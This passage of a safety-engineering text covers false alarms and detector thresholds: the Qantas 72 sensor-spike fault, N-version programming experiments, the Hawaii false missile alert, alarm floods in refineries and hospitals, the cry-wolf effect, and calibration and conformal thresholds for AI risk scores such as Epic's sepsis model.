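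The table follows the first pitch-down as Airbus reconstructed it in a simulator, which reproduced the recorded elevator movement.

| Time since first spike began | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Value used | What the computer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | about 2.3° | about 2.3° | 2.3° | Averaged the two sensors |
| 0 seconds | spike | 2.3° | 2.3° | Began to hold the last good value |
| Under 1 second | about 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° | Kept the unit, because the spike had ended in time |
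| 1.2 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° | Ended the hold during a second spike and accepted the new average |
| About 1.6 seconds | about 2.3° | 2.3° | falling from 26° | Limited how fast the value could return to normal |

At a 26-degree angle of attack, the aircraft would have been close to a stall or in one, so two protections pushed the nose down. One could move the elevators by up to 4 degrees and the other by up to 6, but the computers added the two together and moved the elevators by 10 degrees.

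Two of the other safeguards made matters worse. The rate limit did not apply to the jump up to 26 degrees but slowed the return, so the protections stayed active for about 1.8 seconds after a spike that needed to last only 0.4 seconds beyond the hold. A range check switched off the 4-degree protection if the angle was above 30 degrees. The spike alone would have failed that check, but averaging it with a good reading brought it back into range.

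Other limits made the same fault very unlikely to push the nose down just before landing, when it would have been most dangerous. Below 500 feet, the 4-degree protection activated only if the measured angle stayed high for two seconds, and a spike that long would have caused the computers to reject the unit. The 6-degree protection worked only at high speed with the landing gear and flaps retracted. The two-second requirement would also have delayed the 4-degree protection during a real approach to a stall at low altitude.

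#### Why nobody caught it earlier

The air data unit's self-tests covered almost every problem its designers could foresee, but none checked for values with the wrong labels. The unit detected trouble in its other half, which measured the aircraft's attitude and motion, and marked that data as invalid, but it continued to mark the false angles of attack as valid. A rule that rejected all the unit's data after an attitude fault would have prevented the accident, but it would also discard good air data whenever only the attitude half failed.

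Airbus had come close to finding the weakness in its 1992 safety assessment, which included a nose-down command that the crew could not counteract and rated it hazardous. The assessment identified only one way for false data to cause this command: two units failing at the same time, with a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. Airbus had also considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that the algorithm could handle them. In its experience, very few spikes occurred on any one flight. The unit manufacturer's FMEA did not include repeated spikes that the unit failed to detect.

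The 1.2-second hold was also a late addition. Airbus had started with the algorithm from the smaller A320, which had no hold. During a test flight in December 1991, sensors 2 and 3 were briefly wrong together and the computers rejected sensor 1, which was right. Airbus redesigned the algorithm to fix that problem, but the redesign introduced the new one. European regulators told the Bureau that they would not normally look closely at such a change.

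After the accident, Airbus first gave crews a procedure for the fault, then redesigned the algorithm so that spikes 1.2 seconds apart could no longer cause a pitch-down. The original algorithm was vulnerable because it used a single sample without checking it. A programmer can usually prevent this by comparing the new value with the other sensors before using it, but the program then needs a fallback if they still disagree. Airbus also reviewed how the computers handled other flight data and found several smaller weaknesses, all when one of the three units was already out of action. The units' manufacturer improved their self-test.

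A330s and the closely related A340s flew more than 28 million hours with the old algorithm, and this was the only known case in which it caused a pitch-down. That is within the regulators' limit of one hazardous failure in 10 million hours, although Airbus had aimed for one in a billion. No practical amount of test flying was likely to reveal the flaw in the algorithm. At one event per 28 million hours, a 2,000-hour test programme would have had about a 1 in 14,000 chance of encountering it. The same air data unit on the same aircraft had also produced spikes in September 2006 without a pitch-down, so the fault in the unit was not enough by itself to cause one.

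An engineer could have found the weakness in an afternoon by injecting two half-second spikes into a simulator and varying the gap between them. Testing gaps of up to three seconds in steps of 0.04 seconds would have taken only 75 runs. But Airbus's simulator had several hundred inputs, and nobody could try every pattern on all of them. Someone would have had to think of testing repeated spikes, or let a program generate strange patterns at random.

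### Independently written programs

The A330's flight computers had some protection against each other's errors. During the first pitch-down, a monitoring channel in the computer that was moving the elevators detected a discrepancy, and the system transferred control to other computers. Those computers used the same algorithm, and one of them commanded the second pitch-down. Programs written by different people might provide better protection.

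N-version programming applies this idea. Several teams each write a program from the same specification without talking to each other, and the system uses the majority result. Algirdas Avižienis of UCLA, whose definitions of fault and failure appear earlier, had promoted the method since the 1970s. If the programs fail independently, three that each fail once in 10,000 cases would produce a wrong majority only about three times in 100 million.

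John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simple missile defence system. Each program read radar data and computed 241 true-or-false results, including whether to launch an interceptor, and had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further cases and compared the answers with those of a program they had tested more thoroughly.

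The programs were generally reliable. Six never failed, and on average a program failed in about 700 of the million cases. But different programs often failed on the same cases.

| Programs that failed on the same case | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

In 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened in about 126 cases. Groups of three programs using a majority vote averaged about 37 failures per million cases, 19 times better than a single program, but independent failures would have reduced that to about one per million. The experiment counted any wrong answer as a failure, so it doesn't show whether voting is better at preventing false launches or at preventing misses.

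#### Why failures coincide

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained in 1985 why this should happen even if the teams never communicate. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a program by a randomly chosen team fails on input *x*. The chance that one program fails on a random input is the average of θ, written E[θ]. Two independent teams both fail on input *x* with probability θ(*x*)², so over all inputs:

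P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Var(θ), the variance of θ, measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. It is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose one input in 1,000 is hard, half of all teams get it wrong, and nobody fails on the others. A single program fails on one input in 2,000. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on one input in 4 million, but in this example they both fail on one in 4,000.

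Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that deliberately use different methods, A and B. Each method has its own difficulty function:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same inputs are hard for both methods. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and the programs then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, several students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which loses precision for some inputs. A team that had to use a different method would not have made that error, though it might have made others. The model shows that negative covariance is possible, but a designer who wants to claim its benefit has to know which inputs are hard for each method.

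#### The dispute over the experiment

Avižienis and his colleagues objected that the experiment did not represent N-version programming as engineers should practise it, because the programmers were students, the rules for developing the programs were too loose, and 200 tests were too few. They argued that more thorough testing would have removed many of the shared faults before the programs went into service.

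Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the assumption of independence, because engineers were using it to claim extremely low failure rates. They had never concluded that the method was useless. Some of their programmers had worked in industry, and those with more experience had not written noticeably better programs. UCLA's own experiments had also relied on students.

Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument on the point their experiment addressed. More testing would lower the failure rates, but the faults that survive it are likely to involve the hard inputs, where programs tend to fail together. Their critics are right that the size of the effect may not carry over to professional projects. An engineer can expect some benefit from a second program, but should not multiply the two failure rates. As with the beta factor for sensors, shared failures usually dominate,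 and there is no good way to measure their rate in advance.

Separate teams would also have done little to help Qantas 72. The 1.2-second hold and the unchecked sample were in the design the programmers had to implement, so every team that followed it correctly would have reproduced the fault. Guarding against that kind of error requires a second team to decide independently what the program should do when its three sensors disagree.

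## Designing the controls and the alarm display

Software that rejects every false reading will still send a false alarm if an authorised person tells it to. On 13 January 2018, a warning officer at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent the whole state a false alert about an incoming ballistic missile. No sensor had reported a missile, and no program had malfunctioned. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones and television screens.

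### The Hawaii missile alert

The agency had been preparing for a North Korean missile since April 2017. In its drills, a supervisor phoned the officers on duty, pretending to be US Pacific Command, the military headquarters that would report a real launch. Each drill ended with a test message, according to the first findings of the FCC, the US communications regulator (Wiley, 2018, *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*). The message was supposed to stop at FEMA, the federal agency whose system relays real alerts to the public.

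The night supervisor ran one drill early that morning without trouble, then decided to run another, unannounced, at the 8 a.m. shift change, when the incoming officers would find it hardest to respond. The day supervisor thought the drill was for the outgoing shift, so wasn't there to supervise. At 8:05 the night supervisor played a recording over the phone. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but the text in between came from a live alert and included the sentence "This is not a drill."

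The investigators disagree about where that sentence came from. Wiley says that the recording departed from the agency's drill script. Oliveira (2018) says in the state's own inquiry, *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018*, that the supervisor recorded the notification script from the checklist manual, and recommends removing the live wording from it. The error may therefore have been in the written procedure. Either way, the drill resembled a real attack report too closely, as NORAD's line tests had in 1980.

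The officer at the alerting terminal opened a drop-down menu that listed "test missile alert" and "missile alert" together, and he selected "missile alert." The confirmation prompt read, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" The same prompt appeared before a test, and the software did not show him the message again. He clicked "yes" at 8:07. The software was about a month old, and Oliveira found that many of the officers considered their training on it inadequate.

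#### What the officer believed

On the day of the alert, the governor said an employee had "pushed the wrong button", according to Bloomberg's *Hawaii Missile Alert Was Caused by Human Error, Officials Say* (2018). In his written statement, however, the officer said he had heard "This is not a drill" but not "exercise", and sent the alert because he thought the attack was real. He later told a reporter that he had been "100 percent sure", according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Botched missile alert inspires broad FCC recommendations*.

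Wiley would not confirm this account because the officer had refused an interview, but noted that the officer had correctly remembered the wording of the recording. The FCC had accepted the account by April. McGinnis (2018) told a Senate committee in *Hawaii False Missile Alert* that the officer was the only one who mistook the drill for a real event. Oliveira reports that colleagues had seen the officer confuse drills with real events at least twice before, which makes it more plausible that he mistook this one too.

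His belief matters to a designer because the obvious software improvements would have helped only if he had meant to send a test.

| Change | If he believed the attack was real | If he meant to send a test |
|---|---|---|
| Separate screens for tests and live alerts | No help, because he would have opened the live screen | Probably prevents the alert |
| A prompt saying that the alert is live and public | No help, because he would have agreed | Probably prevents the alert |
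| A drill recording without live wording | Probably prevents the alert | No help |
| A supervisor in the room | Probably prevents the alert | May prevent the alert |
| A second officer who has to approve the message | Prevents the alert if the second officer recognises the drill | Prevents the alert if the second officer reads the message |

The better-supported account is that the drill and the lack of supervision caused the alert, and the software only failed to stop it. Staffing problems made the error more likely. The agency had four vacancies in the warning centre, and Oliveira found that concerns about this officer's work went back more than ten years. In *All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report*, Hara (2018) criticised middle managers for not acting on poor performance. The agency dismissed the officer, but the dismissal did not change the menu that the next officer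 would use.

The frequency of the drills also mattered. Oliveira counted 26 earlier practice runs without an error, which is weak evidence of safety. If officers made this mistake in one drill out of 50, they would have a 59 percent chance of completing 26 drills correctly. In December the agency had told every shift to run the checklist at least twice a week. Three shifts would run more than 300 drills a year, so even one mistake in 1,000 drills would produce a false alert about every three years.

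#### Why the correction took 38 minutes

The agency's staff realised within about two minutes that the alert was false. By 8:09 the director had told the governor, David Ige. At 8:12 the staff sent a cancellation, which only instructs phone networks and broadcasters to stop repeating the alert. It does not remove messages from phones or notify people that the danger is over.

The staff spent most of the next 15 minutes phoning county officials and broadcasters, while calls from the public jammed the agency's lines. They posted a correction on Twitter and Facebook at 8:20. Ige shared it four minutes later, and later explained that he had not known his Twitter password. The staff did not meet to discuss sending a correction through the alerting system itself until 8:27, 20 minutes after the alert.

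They then had to choose an event code, which broadcasting equipment uses to identify the type of message. They wrongly believed they had to consult FEMA about this. One call failed, and the next reached a FEMA employee who agreed with their choice within 45 seconds. The consultation accounts for only a few minutes of the delay. A manager began writing the correction at 8:31 and prepared it for both phones and broadcasters, and it went out at 8:45.

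Most of the delay therefore came from having no message and no procedure ready. The last steps of the checklist covered a missile that was going to miss Hawaii, but not a false alert. Oliveira found that the agency's planners had already noticed the need for an "all clear" message. He concluded that the delay would not have happened if the agency had finished work on it in the previous two months.

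### Rules for the controls

The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the false alert and the delay in correcting it. Most of the safeguards that investigators recommended also apply to other controls that can trigger drastic actions, but each has a drawback.

Tests and live alerts should have clearly distinct modes. Wiley found that other agencies commonly use a separate login or a separate program for live alerts, with watermarks or colours to distinguish the two. With separate modes, however, an officer may leave the terminal in test mode and then issue a real warning that reaches nobody. The screen should therefore show the mode at all times, and test mode should expire when the drill ends.

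A confirmation prompt should state the consequence. Oliveira proposed asking whether the officer wanted to send a "Real World Ballistic Missile Alert". The prompt could also display the alert's full text and the number of people who will receive it. People learn to click "yes" on a prompt that appears in every drill, so the prompt for a live alert should look different and appear only then. The US Department of Homeland Security's inspector general called for alerting software to include a preview and a cancel function, according to the Associated Press' *Hawaii's false missile alert leads to new recommendations*. Hawaii's software already had a way to cancel an alert, but cancelling did little for people who had already read it.

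A second person should approve any alert that affects a large part of the population. McGinnis testified that this alone would have prevented the Hawaii alert. Some shifts already used two people, according to Hara, but the software did not require it. As with sensors, the benefit depends on whether the second person's errors are independent of the first's. If each officer mistakes one drill in 1,000 for an attack, and a recording that deceives one has a 10 percent chance of deceiving the other, both will be wrong in one drill in 10,000, compared with one in a million if their errors were independent. Instead of relying on the same recording, the second officer could call Pacific Command back. There is time for this because a missile from North Korea would leave roughly 12 to 15 minutes of warning. The agency also needs a rule for shifts with only one qualified officer.

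The last rule is to write the correction before anyone needs it. McGinnis recommended sending corrections through the same systems as the false alert, since people who got the alert on their phones may not follow the agency on Twitter. Hawaii had a false-alert template and an "all clear" menu option within two weeks. A correction sent by mistake during a real attack would bring people out of shelter, so the "all clear" option needs a second person and a clear prompt as much as the alert does.

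### Alarm floods

Badly designed displays can also keep operators from responding effectively to alarms. On 24 July 1994, a lightning storm disturbed Texaco's refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, and an explosion followed more than four hours later. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. In the 10.7 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.3 seconds. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, says that the number of alarms made the operators' response less effective and that the screens gave them no proper overview.

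Many alarms in such a flood are true, but they signal consequences of a problem the operator already knows about. Others require no action. At Milford Haven, 87 percent of the 2,040 configured alarms had high priority, so the priority levels were almost useless for deciding which alarms to handle first.

Two sets of guidance now dominate the field. EEMUA 191 is a British industry guide, first published in 1999 and now in its fourth edition. ISA-18.2 is the American standard, and IEC 62682 is its international counterpart. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), from a chemical engineers' body, combines their limits in a table, which includes the following:

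| Measure for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
| Time in an alarm flood | less than 1% | more than 2.5% |
| Alarms that have stayed on for about a day | fewer than 5 | more than 20 |
| Alarms that flicker on and off | none | more than 5 |

An alarm flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the ten-minute count falls below five. The guidance also recommends that about 80 percent of alarms have low priority, 15 percent medium and 5 percent high.

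The target of one alarm in ten minutes is based on the assumption that an operator needs about that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant respond. It is a rule of thumb for large control rooms, and published limits differ slightly. Meeting it is difficult but possible, since about a third of the 37 refinery and petrochemical consoles that Reising and Montgomery (2005) surveyed did so in normal operation.

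A daily average alarm rate can hide alarm floods. A console that received 130 alarms in one half hour and 14 during the rest of the day would average one alarm every ten minutes. Chemical Engineering's *Facts at your Fingertips* therefore recommends plotting the rate over time. It reports that peaks above 250 alarms in ten minutes are common in poorly performing systems.

#### Justifying, setting and suppressing alarms

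In the main procedure, which engineers call rationalisation, a team that includes operators goes through the alarms and asks what the operator should do about each one. Events that need no response belong in a log. For the rest, the team records the cause, the right response, the consequence of not responding and the time available. Priority depends on how severe the consequence is and how soon it would occur, so an alarm with a severe consequence five minutes away ranks above one whose consequence is mild or distant.

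The alarm limit also depends on how long the operator needs to respond. Suppose the pipeline's pressure can rise by 0.5 bar a minute, and an operator needs eight minutes to find the cause and reduce the flow. If the valves close at 48 bar, the alarm must sound at 44. If starting a pump often raises the pressure to 44.5 bar, this limit will cause frequent nuisance alarms. Raising the limit would prevent them but leave the operator too little time to act, so the team would do better to change how the pump starts or suppress the alarm briefly during startup.

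If an alarm starts at 44 bar, a pressure that hovers around that limit can start and stop it dozens of times an hour. A deadband prevents this by clearing the alarm only when the pressure falls to a lower limit, such as 43 bar. It does not delay the first alarm, but it keeps the alarm on after the pressure has dropped back below 44 bar. Waiting several seconds before starting the alarm prevents short spikes from triggering it, as a persistence requirement does for automatic actions.

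Suppression hides alarms that follow from another alarm. When a pump stops unexpectedly, the operator may receive one alarm for the pump, a second for low flow and a third for low pressure. The control system can hide the last two whenever the pump has stopped. This is risky if the system is wrong about the pump. At Milford Haven, the displayed position of the valve was false, so a suppression rule that relied on it might have hidden an alarm that could have revealed the error. Operators can also "shelve" a nuisance alarm, which hides it for a limited time.

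The Safety Centre suggests starting with the few alarms that repeat most often, and reviewing the whole list if that is not enough. Engineers can estimate the effect of proposed changes by replaying the past month's alarms with the new settings. They should also replay past emergencies, since a change that reduces alarms in an ordinary month may also suppress an alarm that mattered in an emergency. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* says that meeting EEMUA 191 may mean reducing alarms tenfold, but that the number of alarms is not the only thing that matters.

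### Hospital monitors

Hospitals have a worse alarm problem than most refineries. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm for 461 adults in intensive care at one California medical centre. In 31 days, the monitors on 77 beds generated more than 2.5 million alarms. Most only appeared on a screen, but about 380,000 were audible, or 187 per occupied bed per day. A nurse with two such patients would hear an average of 2.6 alarms every ten minutes, usually while doing something else. That rate is in the "poor" range for a refinery.

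Researchers checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms against the recorded signals and judged 89 percent of them false. Accuracy varied greatly by alarm type. *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise* reports that 68.7 percent of alarms for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping blood, were true, compared with 3.3 percent for ventricular bradycardia, a very slow rhythm. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93 percent were still nuisances because the episodes were too short to need treatment.

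The measures that work in refineries also reduce alarms in hospitals. Görges, Markewitz and Westenskow (2009) observed an intensive care unit for 200 hours and recorded 1,214 alarms, of which staff ignored 41 percent and responded to another 36 percent without useful effect. They calculated that a 14-second delay would have removed half of these alarms, and a 19-second delay two-thirds. Such a delay is reasonable for a slightly low oxygen reading but not for a stopped heart.

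Whalen and colleagues (2014) changed the default alarm limits on a heart ward in Boston, removed audible warnings that reset themselves, and raised some important alarms to the highest level so that a nurse had to respond. Audible alarms fell by 89 percent, from about 88,000 to 10,000 a week.

A newer randomised trial was less encouraging. Bonafide and colleagues (2018) had staff on some wards of a children's hospital use daily meetings to review the patients with the most alarms. These patients had fewer alarms afterwards, but the wards' overall alarm rate did not fall significantly compared with the control wards. Discussing a few patients each day apparently reduces alarms less than changing the settings for everyone.

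Nobody has shown convincingly that these changes are safe. Whalen and colleagues saw no harm to patients, but a single ward may go years between alarms that would have saved someone, so a few weeks without harm are weak evidence of safety. Paine and colleagues (2016) reviewed 32 studies and called wider limits, delays and frequent electrode changes promising but unproven.

### How false alarms change behaviour

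One reason to remove false alarms is the cry-wolf effect, the tendency to ignore alarms after too many false ones. The engineering psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished two kinds of trust in a warning system. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means assuming that all is well when it is silent. One would expect false alarms to reduce compliance and missed events to reduce reliance.

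Both affect how many events people deal with in time. If *h* is the detector's hit rate, *c* the probability that a person acts on a true alarm, and *d* the probability that the person notices an event without one, then:

P(event handled) = *h* × *c* + (1 − *h*) × *d*

Suppose a sensitive alarm catches 99 percent of events but gives so many false alarms that people act on only 60 percent of the true ones. A stricter alarm catches 90 percent of events, and people act on 95 percent of its true alarms. If people notice one in ten of the events an alarm misses, they respond to about 60 percent of all events with the sensitive alarm and about 87 percent with the stricter one. If the cry-wolf effect is that strong, the best threshold for a detector alone may be too low for a detector and a person together.

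In a laboratory experiment, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave people a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were true. Most participants responded to roughly the same percentage of alarms as were true. This is a poor strategy for people who cannot tell true alarms from false ones, because someone who responds to a random quarter of the alarms will miss about three-quarters of the real events, even if the detector catches them all.

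Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, compared the effects of false alarms and misses. They had 32 students keep a cursor on a moving target while watching gauges for faults, aided by an automatic alarm that was prone to false alarms for some students and to misses for others. Misses appeared to reduce only reliance, while false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance and did more damage to overall performance. One likely reason is that a false alarm is conspicuous and interrupts the work, whereas the user may never notice a miss. Missing a fault in the experiment harmed nobody, so the result does not mean that a false alarm is worse than a miss in a power plant.

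#### Studies outside the laboratory

In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Wickens and different colleagues looked for the same effect among real air traffic controllers. They analysed 495 alerts warning that two aircraft were getting too close. Of these, 45 percent were false, with rates ranging from 28 to 58 percent between control centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no sign that these controllers ignored true alerts or responded to them more slowly. Often the controllers had redirected an aircraft before the alert sounded.

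Studies of public warnings conflict on the effect of false alarms. About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. Deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher where that share was one standard deviation higher. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States and found no link between a county's actual share of false alarms and whether people said they took shelter. Residents also thought the warnings were more accurate than they were.

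There is some evidence of a cry-wolf effect in hospitals. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital and found that they responded more slowly when there had been more alarms that needed no action in the previous two hours. A larger video study by the same group in 2017 recorded 11,745 alarms, of which only 0.5 percent needed action. Nurses typically took about ten minutes to respond, but only about one minute if the alarm signalled a potentially fatal heart rhythm.

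#### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement probably arises because some people can check an alarm and others can't. Controllers can see on radar whether two aircraft are converging, so they can tell which alerts to ignore. Participants in many experiments have only the alarm, or can check it only by neglecting another task. The nurses' quick response to the most serious alarms suggests that they also use what they know to choose which ones to ignore, though less accurately than controllers do.

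The studies also measure different things. A researcher who counted only unanswered alerts would have found a cry-wolf effect among the controllers, even though the alerts they left unanswered seem to have been the false ones. Surveys record what people say they did, which may be more cautious than what they did. Casualty figures avoid that problem, but an area with many false warnings may also differ in its housing or how hard its tornadoes are to detect. The hospital findings have a similar weakness, because a nurse whose patients set off many alarms may simply be busier.

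How often people hear alarms also matters. A resident who hears a few tornado warnings a year has little chance to learn how often they are false, and may count a tornado that hit the next town as a near miss. A nurse can hear more alarms in one shift than that resident will hear in a lifetime. Responding is also easier to justify when it means going down to the basement than when it means abandoning another patient.

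Removing false alarms should therefore help most where alarms are frequent and people have no quick way to check them. Where false alarms are unavoidable, showing the evidence behind an alarm may help more than slightly reducing the number of false alarms. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested this with students who decided each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice, using advice that sometimes gave a false alarm. Slightly reducing the false alarms had little effect on whether the students followed the advice. They followed it more often and made better decisions when the forecast included the probability of freezing.

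## Setting and keeping the alarm threshold of an AI component

Like the road-ice forecast, most AI components give a number for each case, and engineers set the alarm threshold on that number. It usually runs from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, so people easily mistake it for a probability. A well-studied example is Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic's software manages patient records in many US hospitals. Every 15 minutes, the model gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) points out that a score of 60 does not mean a 60 percent risk.

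### From a score to a probability

The first version of Epic's model used logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of learned detector. It multiplies each input, such as temperature or heart rate, by a weight and adds the results to get a total, *z*. It then converts *z* to a number between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Training adjusts the weights so that past patients who developed sepsis get high scores and the others get low ones. The second version adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. A neural network that detects pedestrians computes *z* with millions of weights, but it often applies the same formula as its last step.

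The formula keeps the output between 0 and 1, but the output isn't necessarily a probability. Neural networks are often overconfident, because training can keep pushing scores towards 0 or 1 after the network has classified nearly all its examples correctly. Developers also often train on a set with a much higher proportion of events than the detector will encounter in use, since a network trained on one event per million examples learns little about events.

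An engineer can correct the second problem if the training data and the cases in use differ only in their base rate. Suppose half the training examples were events, and the detector gives a new case a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. If only one case in 1,000 is an event in use, Bayes' rule divides those odds by 999, and the probability is about 0.9 percent.

#### Measuring and correcting calibration

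A detector is calibrated if events make up 30 percent of the cases it scores at 0.3, and the same holds for every other score. To check this, engineers group cases with known outcomes by score and compare each group's average score with its share of events. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of cases in each group. The table gives an invented example with 10,000 cases.

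| Average score | Cases | Share that were events | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 9,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.30 | 900 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The expected calibration error is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.20 + 0.01 × 0.45, or about 0.03. High scores are so rare that they hardly affect this average, even though the scores in the last row imply a 90 percent chance that an alarm is true and only 45 percent of those alarms are. An engineer should therefore examine the gap near the alarm threshold.

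A small calibration error can also mislead when events are rare. Dutta and colleagues measured an error of 0.05 for the second version of Epic's model at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals where 2.9 percent of visits involved sepsis. A model that gave every patient a score of zero would have had a lower error, 0.029. Epic's scores still ranked patients well, but they should not be read as percentage chances of sepsis.

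Engineers correct the scores by fitting a curve that converts them to observed frequencies, using cases not used in training. Temperature scaling, the simplest method, divides *z* by a constant. If the constant is 2, a *z* of 4.6 becomes 2.3, and the score falls from 0.99 to 0.91. Guo and colleagues (2017) reduced one image classifier's calibration error from about 17 percent to about 1 percent this way. Platt scaling also fits an offset, and isotonic regression can fit any curve that never falls.

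None of these methods puts a lower-scoring case above a higher-scoring one, so they can't raise the ROC curve. Calibration only lets an engineer apply the cost rule to the score. The methods also need examples of real events, which an engineer calibrating a missile-attack detector doesn't have.

### False alarms with no part broken

Some false alarms come from inputs that resemble the event. A patient recovering from major surgery may have a fever and a fast pulse without any infection. A detector can also rely on something that merely accompanied the event in its training data. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that treated background snow as evidence of a bear. It would probably raise a false alarm for a dog in the snow. Testing it on more pictures from the same source might not reveal the problem, because snow would still predict bears in those pictures.

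Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it receives in use. According to the National Academies, it can arise when the training data have gaps or come from a simulator, or when rare situations become more common. This last change can increase errors because training tends to sacrifice accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones. A system trained on images from a university hospital may therefore make more errors at a hospital for military veterans.

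The COVID-19 pandemic changed the mix of hospital patients within weeks. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, found that Epic's sepsis model gave 43 percent more alerts a day early in the pandemic, even though the hospitals had 35 percent fewer patients. Alerts per patient had more than doubled with no change to the model. Some of the extra alerts may have been true, since severe COVID-19 can cause sepsis and hospitals had postponed operations on healthier patients. But a threshold that gave nurses a manageable number of alerts in January could give them too many to handle by April.

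The base rate can also be far lower in use than in the test set. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* reports a study of Epic's separate model for children, covering 166,943 emergency visits in New York. Only 189 of the children had sepsis. The model caught 36 percent of them, and 3 percent of its alerts were true. These figures imply that the model raised false alarms for only about 1.3 percent of children without sepsis, but there were almost 900 such children for every child with sepsis. If a developer tested the same model on equal numbers of children with and without sepsis, more than 95 percent of its alerts would be true.

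#### Scoring the same case repeatedly

A patient who stays in hospital for five days gets 480 scores, and any of them can trigger an alert. If each score had an independent 0.1 percent chance of causing a false alarm, the patient would have a 9 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a day and a 38 percent chance in five days. The real risk grows more slowly because consecutive scores use mostly the same data, but a longer stay still gives more chances for a false alarm.

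Repeated scoring also makes the positive predictive value ambiguous, because it can be calculated per hospital stay or per prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), analysed 31,951 hospital stays at Tufts Medicine near Boston. It tested a general version of Epic's second model, not adjusted to local patients. When each stay counted once, 14.5 percent of the alerts were true, or about six false alerts for each true one. When each hour was checked for whether sepsis followed an alert within eight hours, only 4 percent were true, or 24 false alerts for each true one. The hourly figure is closer to what a nurse experiences, while the per-stay figure describes how many patients the model flags needlessly.

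Hospitals often silence further alerts for a patient after the first. Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence and measured its effect on the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen event scores higher than a randomly chosen non-event. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The silence reduced the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because early false alerts suppressed later true ones. A hospital could avoid some of this loss by letting a sharp rise in the score end the silence.

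### Using past non-events to limit false alarms

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, can set a threshold without assuming that scores follow a bell curve or are calibrated. To limit false alarms, an engineer needs only past cases in which the event did not occur. The method has four steps:

1. Choose the allowed false-alarm probability, *a*.
2. Run the finished model on *n* past non-events that played no part in its training.
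3. Sort their scores from lowest to highest.
4. Give an alarm only for a score above the one ranked ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *a*)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.

With 999 past non-events and an allowed false-alarm probability of 1 percent, the threshold is the 990th-lowest score. If a new non-event is like the old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It sets off an alarm only if it lands in the top ten, which has a probability of 1 percent. Ties can only lower this probability.

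If *n* is too small, the rank in step 4 exceeds *n*, and no past score is high enough to serve as the threshold. The system could then guarantee a false-alarm probability of at most *a* only by never giving an alarm. To avoid this, *n* must be at least 1/*a* − 1, so a false-alarm probability of one in a million requires at least 999,999 comparable non-events. With exactly that many, the threshold is the highest score among them, and one real event mislabelled as a non-event could raise it so far that the system would miss most attacks.

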